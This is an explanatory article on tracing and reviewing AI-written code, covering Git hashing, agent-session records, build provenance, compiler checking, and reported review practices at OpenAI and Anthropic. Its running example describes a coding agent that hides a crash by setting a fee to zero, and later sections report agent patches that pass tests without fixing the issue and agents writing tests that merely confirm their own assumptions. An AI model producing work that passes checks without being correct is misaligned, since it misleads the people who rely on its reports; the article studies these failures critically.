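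Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This helps reviewers, who read the email, but is less useful to later auditors, who may have only the repository and would have to find the email in an archive. LPAR complains that when defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced them. That is true, but it was also true when a tenth of commits carried a tag.

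A tag could be more useful if it recorded what the AI did. In a reply to Corbet's patch, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily list its tasks, such as design, code generation or tests. If a reviewer knew that one agent had written both a function and its tests, as happened with the library's `late_fee`, they would know to look for a test that only repeated the agent's assumption.

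The kernel's remaining rules mostly require evidence about the patch itself. An assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. A maintainer can run the reproducer without knowing which model wrote it. The assistant must then build and test the fix and state anything it could not check. It must never be the one to send the patch.

### What the commit history proves

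Kernel developers store the kernel's history in Git, the version control system that Torvalds wrote in 2005 and that most software projects now use. Git identifies everything it stores by a hash, a short string computed from the content. Changing one character of the content changes the hash, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two different contents with the same hash.

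When the library's agent commits its change to `late_fee`, Git does the following:

1. It computes a hash of the edited file.
2. It lists every file in the folder with its hash, and computes a hash of that list. The result, called the tree, identifies a complete snapshot of the program.
3. It writes a commit containing the hash of the tree, the hash of the previous commit, the author's name, the date and a message.
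4. It computes a hash of all this, which becomes the commit's identifier.

If $H$ is the hash function, the identifier of the $n$th commit is

$$h_n = H(\text{tree}_n,\; h_{n-1},\; \text{author}_n,\; \text{date}_n,\; \text{message}_n).$$

Because $h_{n-1}$ goes into $h_n$, each identifier depends on the whole history before it. If someone changes the zero in the old commit to 20 cents, the file's hash changes, then the tree's, then the commit's, and then the identifier of every commit after it. An auditor who recorded the latest identifier beforehand can detect the change at once. Without that record, the auditor may miss it, because someone who controls the repository can recompute the whole chain and publish it as the original.

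The strength of the chain also depends on the hash function. Git originally used SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git now detects that kind of attack and also supports a stronger function, SHA-256. Hashing also works for a single change, and Ouroboros, a self-editing agent discussed later, uses it to fingerprint a change during review.

The author's name is much weaker evidence than the hash, because anyone can set it to any text. The same is true of a "Signed-off-by" line, which is not a cryptographic signature. To make a cryptographic signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the commit's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the secret key signed that exact commit. Because the commit includes the previous commit's identifier,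 the signature also ties it to one specific history.

An agent that runs on a programmer's computer may have access to the programmer's key, so a signature doesn't prove that a person read the code or was even at the keyboard. You also can't tell from the hashes which model wrote a line. A file's hash depends only on its final text, so a file containing `return 0` has the same hash whether a person typed it, a model generated it or someone copied it from a website. Git doesn't record the prompt or the conversation unless someone adds them.

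### Linking lines to agent sessions

Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line, but it cannot show whether the change came from a human, an AI or both, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. In January 2026, the company behind the Cursor code editor proposed a common format for recording AI contributions alongside human ones. The makers of several other coding agents supported the specification, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026).

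*Agent Trace*, a guide from the software company Morph, describes what a record contains. For each file, the record lists ranges of lines and marks each range's contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It also gives the model's name and a link to the conversation. A hash of the content helps a tool find the lines again if they move to another file. The suggested hash function, Murmur3, is fast but was not designed to resist forgery, so it does not protect against deliberate changes to the record.

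Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) describes the Agent Trace specification, in simplified terms, as "a standard way to check in prompts with every commit". The specification leaves open where the records should be kept. A developer's note, also called *Agent Trace* (2026), criticizes it for also not explaining how anyone would use the records, and describes a simpler practice in which an agent attaches a transcript of each session to its pull requests.

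Toolmakers have made different choices about storage:

- The agent-trace CLI keeps records in a folder on the programmer's computer and can share them through Git notes, which are annotations attached to commits.
- agentdiff writes a signed record for each commit, with the agent, model, line ranges and an excerpt of the prompt.
- Git AI shows the agent session beside each line in a version of the `blame` display.
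- A tool from GrayCodeAI saves full transcripts on a separate branch of the repository, away from the main history.

All of these records can become detached from the code. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into a single new one. If a person wrote two of the original commits and an agent wrote three, the main history shows only the combined result. Records tied to the original five now refer to commits that aren't on the main branch and that Git may eventually delete. A tool has to identify which lines survived and move their records to the new commit.

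Rewriting history causes the same problem. When a programmer edits a commit message or moves commits onto a newer version of the program, Git gives each affected commit a new identifier. By default, it doesn't copy notes to the new commits or upload them with the code. Even if nobody rewrote history, a record tied to the original commit's identifier wouldn't match the commit in the kernel, because a maintainer who applies an emailed patch creates a new commit.

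Logs stored on one laptop can also disappear with its files, and a link to a conversation stops working once the agent's provider deletes the conversation. Companies may also hesitate to publish transcripts that contain passwords or private discussions. A more basic problem, which signing the records does not solve, is that the recording tool runs on the contributor's own machine, so someone who wants to hide AI use can turn it off and paste the code in.

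Even a complete transcript cannot be checked by rerunning its prompts, because the same prompt can produce different code and the provider may have withdrawn the model. Compiling, which turns code into a program that a computer can run, can however be made exactly repeatable.

### From source code to a running program

People write and review source code, but computers usually run a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. Reviewing the source is useful only if the binary was built from it. In 2024, an attacker who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, published release files containing a script that helped activate a backdoor. The script was not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed it.

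Build provenance is a record of what went into a build and where it took place. Two open standards provide most of the formats and rules for it. The first, in-toto, includes a format for signed statements, each of which gives a file's hash and makes a claim about that file. A project can also use in-toto to define a sequence of steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A verifier then checks that the files leaving one step match those entering the next, so nobody can swap a file between steps unnoticed.

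The second standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), specifies what a statement about a build should contain. This statement, called provenance, identifies the build service, the settings, the source commit and, where known, the other software used. SLSA has three build levels. At level 1, provenance exists. At level 2, a hosted service produces and signs it, so a programmer can't simply write it by hand. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's instructions from accessing its signing key. Otherwise, an agent that can edit those instructions could forge the provenance.

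To use this record, a clerk at the library would compute the hash of the installed program, find the provenance that lists the same hash, check its signature, and confirm that it lists the expected repository and build service. The clerk would still have to trust the build service to record accurately what it did.

Reproducible builds make it possible to test that account. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a compiler inserting the current time or including files in whatever order the disk returns them. Projects fix these problems by setting a standard date, sorting the files and recording the exact versions of their tools. Other people can then rebuild the program on their own machines and compare hashes. An attacker who took over the official build service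 would have to take over those machines too to keep the hashes matching.

### Checking the compiler

People who rebuild a program usually use the same compiler, so a fault in the compiler would appear in every copy. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that nobody can establish what a program does by reading its source code if the compiler is untrustworthy, even when the compiler's own source looks clean.

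David A. Wheeler developed a practical answer, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler to test whether the first one matches its source. Let $A$ be the compiler under suspicion, $s$ its source code, and $T$ a different compiler. Write $X(s)$ for the binary that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. In the simplest case, $A$ was compiled by itself, so a tester first confirms that $A(s) = A$. The tester then compiles the source twice:

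$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s).$$

$B$ will normally have different bytes from $A$, because $T$ translates code in its own way. But if $A$ came from $s$, then $A$ and $B$ are translations of the same program and should behave identically. They should produce the same output when they compile the same source, so $C$ should equal $A$ bit for bit. If $A$ contains something that isn't in $s$, $C$ and $A$ will differ unless $T$ happens to introduce the same thing.

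The second compiler has to compile $s$ correctly and must not share the hidden behaviour, so it should come from an independent source. Independence might be harder to achieve if one AI model had written both compilers. The second compiler can be slow and have flaws that don't affect how it compiles $s$. Compilation also has to be repeatable, and a mismatch doesn't prove an attack. When Wheeler tried the method on the small compiler tcc, he traced initial differences to ordinary flaws in tcc. He later applied the method successfully to the C compiler in GCC, a much larger program.

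A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source. Someone still has to examine the source, but what they find now applies to the compiler that people run.

### One line from prompt to binary

Suppose the library had kept all these records when its agent set the fee for an unreturned book to zero, and had then compiled the program for the front-desk computers.

| Step | Record | What an auditor can learn |
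|---|---|---|
| A librarian asks the agent to stop the crash | Session transcript | What the librarian asked for |
| The agent writes the line | Agent Trace record | Which model and conversation the tool linked to the line |
| The agent commits the change | Commit hash and signature | The exact text, the history before it and the key that signed it |
| The librarian accepts it | Pull request approval or sign-off | Who accepted responsibility |
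| A build service compiles the program | SLSA provenance | Which commit the service reports using |
| Someone else rebuilds it | Reproducible build | Whether the same source and tools give the same binary |
| A tester checks the compiler | Diverse double-compiling | Whether the compiler matches its own source |

An auditor can check the link from the commit to the binary by recomputing the hashes and repeating the build. Checking the link from the conversation to the commit depends on a tool having run alongside the agent and on somebody having kept its output. That link is the most informative one for this fault, because the transcript would show that the librarian asked only for the crash to stop and that the agent chose the zero.

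## OpenAI's million-line codebase with no hand-written code

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI created an empty repository and started building a desktop application under the rule that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write everything, including the tests, documentation and release tools. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, according to *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account by the engineer who set the rule. Three engineers had directed Codex through most of the roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and the team had since grown to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, an agent for office work such as data analysis.

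When Codex failed at a task, the engineers worked out what it lacked and had Codex build that, rather than doing the task themselves. For example, Lopopolo wanted an agent to read Slack messages and sort reports of outages. It first needed a way to store passwords, which required access to the computer's keychain and rules for writing secure code. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said the first month and a half went about ten times slower than programming by hand.

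### Who still looks at the changes

Lopopolo writes in his article that people may review pull requests but don't have to. On a podcast in spring 2026, he said that most human review by then happened after merging. The phrase "0% human review" in the episode's title doesn't quite fit his description. He sometimes glanced at a change before approving it, and he read a sample of the merged code. A person also had to start each release and approve a smoke test, a short check that the main functions work.

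*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), another account from the same team, describes Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board. It says that "humans review the results", but this can mean watching the product rather than reading code. A designer or product manager can file a request on the board and get back a video of the new feature working.

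Output kept rising, although the published figures conflict. Lopopolo told Latent Space that each engineer merged about 3.5 pull requests a day in December 2025 and five to ten a day in January, after a new model came out. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 per engineer per week. The figure of 3.5 a week can't be right, because even seven engineers working at that pace for five months would have merged only about 540 pull requests. If the figure of 70 a week is correct, output rose three- or fourfold from 3.5 a day, not twentyfold.

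### What the team uses instead of reading

The team keeps in the repository whatever Codex needs to know, since an agent can't see a decision people made in a meeting. The engineers first tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task and nobody kept it up to date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. The plans for complex work include a log of decisions. *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo* adds that the documents link to one another and record the commit at which they were last correct. An automatic check fails if Codex updates one document but not the ones linked to it.

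Documents like these could have prevented the fault in `late_fee`. An agent that found the charge for a lost book in a specification would have had no reason to invent a zero. A decision log would also have given an auditor the reason for the change without a session transcript, but an agent logs a decision only if it notices that it is making one. Maintaining the documents could also introduce errors. A "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that don't match how the code behaves and proposes corrections, so it could propose changing a correct document to match faulty code.

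The team relies on automatic checks to enforce the program's structure. Each business area has the same layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, programs that examine code without running it, reject any change that breaks this order. Other rules limit the size of files and set the format of log messages. The error messages include repair instructions, so the agent gets specific feedback after an edit, much like the complexity reports that kept erosion low in the experiment by Chapados and colleagues.

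Early on, the team's designer had Codex add a scheduler for recurring tasks, and the agent put part of it in the code that draws the screen. The engineers reverted the change, which they hadn't yet written down enough of their standards to prevent. A layering rule would now block it, but that rule would still accept a function in the correct layer that returns the wrong number. The team also requires Codex to check the form of data where it enters the program. That would have made the library's agent handle a missing return date explicitly, but the agent could still have chosen zero.

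Agents do most of the reviewing. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for comments, and revises the change until they approve it. Each reviewer works from a document for one role, such as front-end architect or reliability engineer. After an alert about a network call with no time limit, Lopopolo could ask Codex to add the limit and write a rule that every network call must have one. A reviewer with that rule can spot the next missing limit, which an ordinary test on a fast network would probably not reveal.

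At first, the agent that wrote the code acted on every review comment, and some changes never reached a final version. The team then told the reviewers to lean towards merging and to leave out low-priority problems, and it let the coding agent postpone or reject comments. This got changes merged but also let through small faults, which pile up when agents keep extending their own code.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. If three reviewers each miss 30% of serious faults and their misses are independent, $0.3^3$, or about 3%, of those faults get past all three. If all three run on the same model and overlook the same faults, the share is still 30%. The figure for Codex is probably between the two. Different role documents direct the reviewers' attention to different problems but don't give the reviewers different abilities.

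Codex can also watch the program run. For each change, it starts a separate copy of the application with its own logs and performance measurements. It can search the logs and measurements, click through the screens, and record one video of a fault and another of the repair. An engineer can ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can edit and measure repeatedly until it does. This catches crashes, slow screens and buttons that do nothing. But a wrong answer that arrives quickly and without an error message looks normal in every log. The library's bad commit would have made the logs look better, because the crashes stopped.

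The last substitute is regular clean-up. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including the bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down their preferences as "golden principles", such as using a shared function instead of writing a new one for each purpose. Background agents now search for violations and open small pull requests to fix them.

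This kind of clean-up can find the copied code that made up most of the added verbosity in SlopCodeBench. It misses faults that no principle describes, and it can introduce new ones because reorganising code is risky. Lopopolo writes that people can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, but a reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would cover only about seven lines in a minute.

### How long reading would take

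That rate comes from an era when people wrote nearly all code. In a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines over ten months. Based on the results, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, at no more than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. People now often give 200 to 400 lines as an hourly rate, which mixes up the two limits but is a reasonable range for careful work.

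The study has weaknesses. The company that sold Cisco its review software also analysed the data. According to mikeconley.ca, the defect records were so unreliable that the analysts later examined the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. The reviewers could also question the programmer, who had to fix any defects before checking in the code, whereas someone reading a million lines written by Codex could only question another agent.

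Formal inspection, in which several people study the same code and then meet to discuss it, is much slower. *Design and Code Inspections* (1976), the study that introduced the method, found that inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code checked in a less formal walk-through. A University of Washington course slide, *Inspection rate*, puts the effort at up to 40 person-hours for 500 statements, or about 40 person-years for a million lines.

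The table uses the faster, informal rates. The average pull request size of about 667 lines is a million lines divided by 1,500 pull requests, which ignores lines that Codex wrote and later deleted.

| What a person reads | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole repository, once | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| One average pull request | 667 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
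| One engineer's pull requests for a day, at 3.5 a day | 2,333 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| The same at 70 a week, or 14 per working day | 9,333 | 23 | 47 |

If all seven engineers read for four hours every working day, they would need between four and eight months to read the repository once. Codex wrote it in about five months, and would keep changing files they had already read.

The daily figures matter more, because a team that reads every change as it arrives never needs to read the whole codebase at once. This was barely possible in the first five months, when an engineer reading 3.5 pull requests a day at the faster rate would have spent most of the working day on it. At 70 pull requests a week, reading at that rate would take 23 hours a day, assuming that pull requests stayed the same size. The difficulty also extends well beyond this team. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation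 were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

### Reading a sample, or the riskiest parts

Lopopolo compares his position to leading an organisation of 500 engineers, where no leader reads every change. He reads some of the merged code to judge where the agents struggle. Reading a sample works well for spotting habits. If Codex writes its own helper function in one change out of five, a reader will see it within a few dozen changes.

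Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. Suppose someone picks 100 of the 1,500 pull requests at random, reads them carefully and finds nothing serious wrong. As many as 3% of all the pull requests, or 45, could still contain a serious fault, because a sample of that size would miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05.$$

If only one pull request is bad, there is a one in fifteen chance that it is among the 100. Even then, the reader has to recognise the fault, which in `late_fee` was one plausible line.

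The alternative is to read the parts where a mistake could do the most damage. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lopopolo, reports that people on the team still review complex plans and the definitions of interfaces between parts of the program before the agents start work. This is a sensible use of limited time, because an error in a plan can spread through weeks of agents' work and a plan is far shorter than the resulting code. The layered structure would also make it easy to require human review of certain folders, such as those that handle passwords.

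But somebody has to judge a change's risk when it arrives, and the risk can grow afterwards. The fix to `late_fee` looked minor when the librarian merged it and became serious only with the later borrowing rule. A team that reviews by risk would have to reconsider old code whenever something important starts to depend on it. An automatic check could flag these new dependencies, and the team already has the tools to build one.

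People who never read the code also lose track of what is in it. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had "lost track very often" of what the code looked like. A colleague once had Codex replace the tool that connected the agent to the running application, and Lopopolo used the new version without knowing it had changed. The change was in the repository's history, but nothing had led him to look. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to update one another on the state of the program.

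### Böckeler's objection

Six days after the OpenAI article appeared, Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, responded in *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), published on software author Martin Fowler's website. She welcomed the detail about tools and rules but noted that all of it concerned internal quality, meaning whether agents could keep maintaining the code. She found the article lacked any "verification of functionality and behaviour". She also pointed out that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

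The first objection is slightly too strong, since the article describes agents that reproduce a reported bug and operate the application to confirm the repair. But an agent still decides what counts as working. Böckeler makes the point more precisely in her longer article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026). She writes that automatic checks reliably find duplicated code, high complexity and breaches of the architecture. Reviewing models find some problems of meaning, but they cost more and are less dependable. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed bug or a misunderstood instruction, and no check can establish correctness if nobody specified what they wanted. Teams that give agents a lot of freedom mostly rely on tests the agents wrote, which she considers "not good enough yet".

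Lopopolo's later interviews give a partial answer. In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, he describes a feature the team's product manager built with Codex in a week without talking to an engineer. The whole team discussed the written requirements on the first day and saw a demonstration at the end. The tests ran the feature against realistic stand-ins for the other parts of the program, so they exercised real logic.

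Daily use by colleagues also tests behaviour, and is probably the best test the team has, but it catches some errors more easily than others. An employee will notice within minutes that a button doesn't work, but may not notice that a sales analysis has left out one region, because the total can look normal. Böckeler's objection is strongest for errors like the missing region, which none of the five substitutes is well suited to finding.

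### What outsiders can verify

A million lines is a poor measure of what the team achieved. About 250,000 of them are Markdown, a plain-text format, and contain documentation and instructions for the agents inside the product. Codex also rewrote parts of some public software libraries instead of importing them, which added more lines. Agents tend to write more code than a task needs, so a better-built version of the same product might have been much smaller.

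An auditor still has to check the instructions, though, because a sentence in a prompt can change what the product does, and no compiler or type checker will catch an error in it. The rewritten libraries let agents inspect and repair code that would otherwise sit outside the repository, but they lose the benefit of the many other users who had already found the originals' bugs.

The team itself estimated that the product took a tenth of the usual time to build. No second team built the same product by hand, and Lopopolo doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. A comparison would also have to include later maintenance, and nobody knows how much a program this young will need. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how the architecture will hold up over years, and he warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere without similar investment.

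OpenAI has not made this repository public, so outsiders can't sample the pull requests, measure the erosion or count the changes that the team had to undo. The code of Codex itself is public, however. Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into it. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take such an engineer more than 24 hours. These are also estimates, but outsiders can repeat the exercise on the same pull requests.

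The team has published a specification of Symphony that other people's agents can use to build a version of it. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose by 500% on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks of using it. Another company could test whether it gets a similar rise and whether the extra changes are any good. That would be evidence about the method, but OpenAI's own account would still be the only evidence for the quality of the original million lines.

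## Review at Anthropic and studies of people checking AI-written code

Anthropic, like the OpenAI team, relies on agents to review code that agents wrote. It has published an estimate of what its automated reviewer would catch. Other researchers have measured how often people accept AI-written patches and how much programmers learn when AI does part of the work.

### Claude's share of the code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into production, counting only lines it could attribute to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure cautious because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining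 lines came from other automatic tools.

The figures also depend on which teams they cover. In October 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, though "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was more like 50%. The newest figure covers only the team that builds Claude Code. Osmani (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of that team's code.

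Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though the company notes that not all of them agree. They are judging their employer's product, and the June essay reports no test in which people rated code without knowing who wrote it.

### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic began selling Code Review, its review system, in March 2026, when it was already using it on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explains that developers were short of time and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully. A review costs $15–25 on average. At $20 each, reviewing each of the roughly 1,500 pull requests in OpenAI's codebase once would cost about $30,000.

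*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, summarises the Claude Code team's review process. Claude first runs the tests, and a second copy of Claude reads the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and only those that pass the vote reach the pull request. A failed test or a separate security review can block the merge. Finally, a classifier judges how risky the change is and decides how much further review it needs, if any.

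The reviewer also looks beyond the changed lines. In one case Anthropic describes, the reviewer found an old bug in code that a pull request happened to touch. A person reading only the change would probably not have looked for it. This ability would have helped at the library, where the commit that set the fee to zero looked harmless. An agent reviewing the later borrowing rule could have followed it back to `late_fee` and noticed that people who never return books owe nothing.

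According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the code, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Wang and two colleagues write that the team aims for the least human review time "that doesn't raise reverts or incidents".

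The article also has the heading "You land it, you own it", a principle that resembles the kernel's sign-off rule but is harder to apply when a tool lands the code. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July, Claude Tag, which lets staff work with Claude in Slack, was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. The principle is meaningful only if a named person answers for each of those changes.

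### The third of past bugs

To test the reviewer, Anthropic ran it on old changes to its codebase. Some of those changes contained bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, the website of its chatbot, and the company estimated that the reviewer would have flagged about one in three of these bugs. The company doesn't describe its procedure in detail, but a retrospective test of this kind usually goes as follows:

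1. The testers collect past incidents and trace each one to the change that introduced the bug.
2. They restore the repository to its state just before that change.
3. They give the change to the reviewer without saying what went wrong later.
4. They compare the reviewer's comments with the known bug and count the matches.

The result depends on details that Anthropic's essay leaves out, such as the number of incidents and how closely a comment had to match the bug. A tester who already knows the answer may accept a vague warning as a match. The model may also have learned about an incident from its training data.

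The choice of bugs affects the comparison with people even more. Every bug in the test had already got past whatever review Anthropic used at the time, so the original reviewers necessarily score zero on this set. Anthropic's statement that Claude is now catching mistakes its engineers missed is fair, but the test excludes bugs the engineers caught before they reached the website, and Claude might miss many of those. The result therefore supports adding an automated reviewer but provides little evidence about whether a company could remove the human ones.

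The missing two thirds probably include visible bugs that the reviewer overlooked and bugs that can't be seen in the code under review, such as a fault that appears only under heavy load or a mismatch between the assumptions built into two correct programs. A better model would help with the visible bugs, but the others need realistic tests or a gradual release to users. The essay doesn't give the proportion of each.

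A bug from spring 2026 that affected a cache of the model's reasoning got through several kinds of checks. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the software company Tenki, it "passed multiple human and automated code reviews". It also passed unit tests, tests of the whole program and automated verification, and Anthropic's staff did not catch it in their own use.

A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose that a company merges 10,000 changes, that 30 of them later cause incidents, and that the reviewer objects to 10 of those 30. The share of its objections that point to an incident is

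$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct objections}}{\text{correct objections} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

If the reviewer also objects to 1% of the other 9,970 changes, it raises about 100 false alarms, and one objection in 11 is correct. If it objects to 20% of them, only one in 200 is correct, and developers will soon stop reading its comments. In both cases it would have "caught a third" of the bad changes, as would a program that objected to a random third of all changes, if the testers counted any objection to a bad change as a catch.

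Anthropic's agents vote on findings to reduce false alarms, but they can vote down a real bug that only one of them identified. In March, the company reported that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% with the new system. Some of the additional comments must be useful, but the increase alone doesn't show how many were correct.

A test based on incidents also miscounts bugs that never cause one. The zero in `late_fee` crashed nothing, so such a test would have counted a reviewer's objection to it as a false alarm and would not have counted an approval as a miss. To measure both errors, experts would need to examine a random sample of ordinary changes, including ones the reviewer passed. A company could also withhold the automated review from a random sample of low-risk changes and compare the faults that later turn up in reviewed and unreviewed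 changes.

### Reverts and successful sessions

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%, according to paddo. These figures from ordinary use are encouraging, since many careless changes should have raised the share.

The share of bad changes can fall even while their number rises. If a team reverts 5% of 1,000 merged pull requests and later 3% of 2,000, its reverts rise from 50 to 60. The share can also fall because the average change has become smaller or safer. Changes from September also had less time to go wrong before the article appeared in mid-October, unless the team tracked each month's changes for the same length of time.

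Reverts and incidents are also a weak target to use when cutting human review, because both depend on somebody noticing a problem. If people read less of the code, they may find fewer silent faults, which would lower the revert rate. For example, the library never reverted the zero, so it counts as a good change by this measure.

The June essay's figures for successful sessions have a similar problem. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude graded the sessions, and counted one as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. The librarian's session would have met that standard, because users don't correct faults they don't notice, and a grader with the same blind spots as the Claude that wrote the code may miss them too. Anthropic could test the grader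 by having people grade some of the same sessions, with time to run the code. A steady rise is still informative if the grader and the mix of tasks stay the same, but the 76% doesn't measure the share of tasks with correct code.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Tests can also pass code that people would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with people's judgments on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and an automated grader runs tests on its patch.

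METR hired four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The automated grader had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the other 31 to check whether the grader was rejecting good patches, and found that it had done so on only one of 27 issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

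They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had really merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of these, so about 15 patches that had once been good enough no longer were. METR used this figure as a baseline to allow for the maintainers' strictness. If they would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

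The baseline is uncertain because 47 patches is a small sample. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be as low as about 54%, which would raise the 50% in the example to 63%, or as high as about 80%, which would lower it to 43%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But the gap appeared in all three projects, and it remained when METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

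Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. These failures are very different for an auditor. A maintainer can ask for better variable names, but a patch that passes its tests without fixing the issue has the same kind of fault as `late_fee`.

The agents benefited because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after comments. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

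The study found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year and not statistically significant. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

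In June 2026, Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin, published FrontierCode, a newer benchmark meant to include the maintainers' standards in the score. More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours each preparing its tasks, according to AI Beat (2026). For each task, a maintainer of the project wrote a list of criteria covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features and other qualities. This applies a maintainer's judgement to many patches, but the list can cover only the faults the maintainer anticipated.

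### Time and understanding

Most data on review in companies comes from firms that sell tools for programmers. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one such firm, Faros AI, found that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and that review time rose by 91%. If the 91% refers to the time people spend reading each pull request, total reading time rose by a factor of about $1.98 \times 1.91 \approx 3.8$. If it refers to the time from opening a pull request to approving it, much of the increase may be waiting, and people may have read no more than before. Teams that use a lot of AI may also differ from other teams in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the whole change.

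The code review company CodeRabbit reported in December 2025 that it had found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human code across 470 pull requests. An issue is anything a reviewer objects to, from a confusing name to a security hole, so 1.7 times as many issues doesn't necessarily mean 1.7 times as many failures for users. Together, the two data sets suggest that reviewers have more code to read and that each piece needs more attention.

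People may check AI-written code less when it looks finished. Crosley's *Anthropic measured what works* summarises Anthropic's research on how people use Claude. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a program, users gave clearer directions but evaluated the result less. The share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 percentage points lower, the share who checked facts was 3.7 points lower, and the share who questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. These differences are small, and the research covers users in general, most of whom aren't professional code reviewers.

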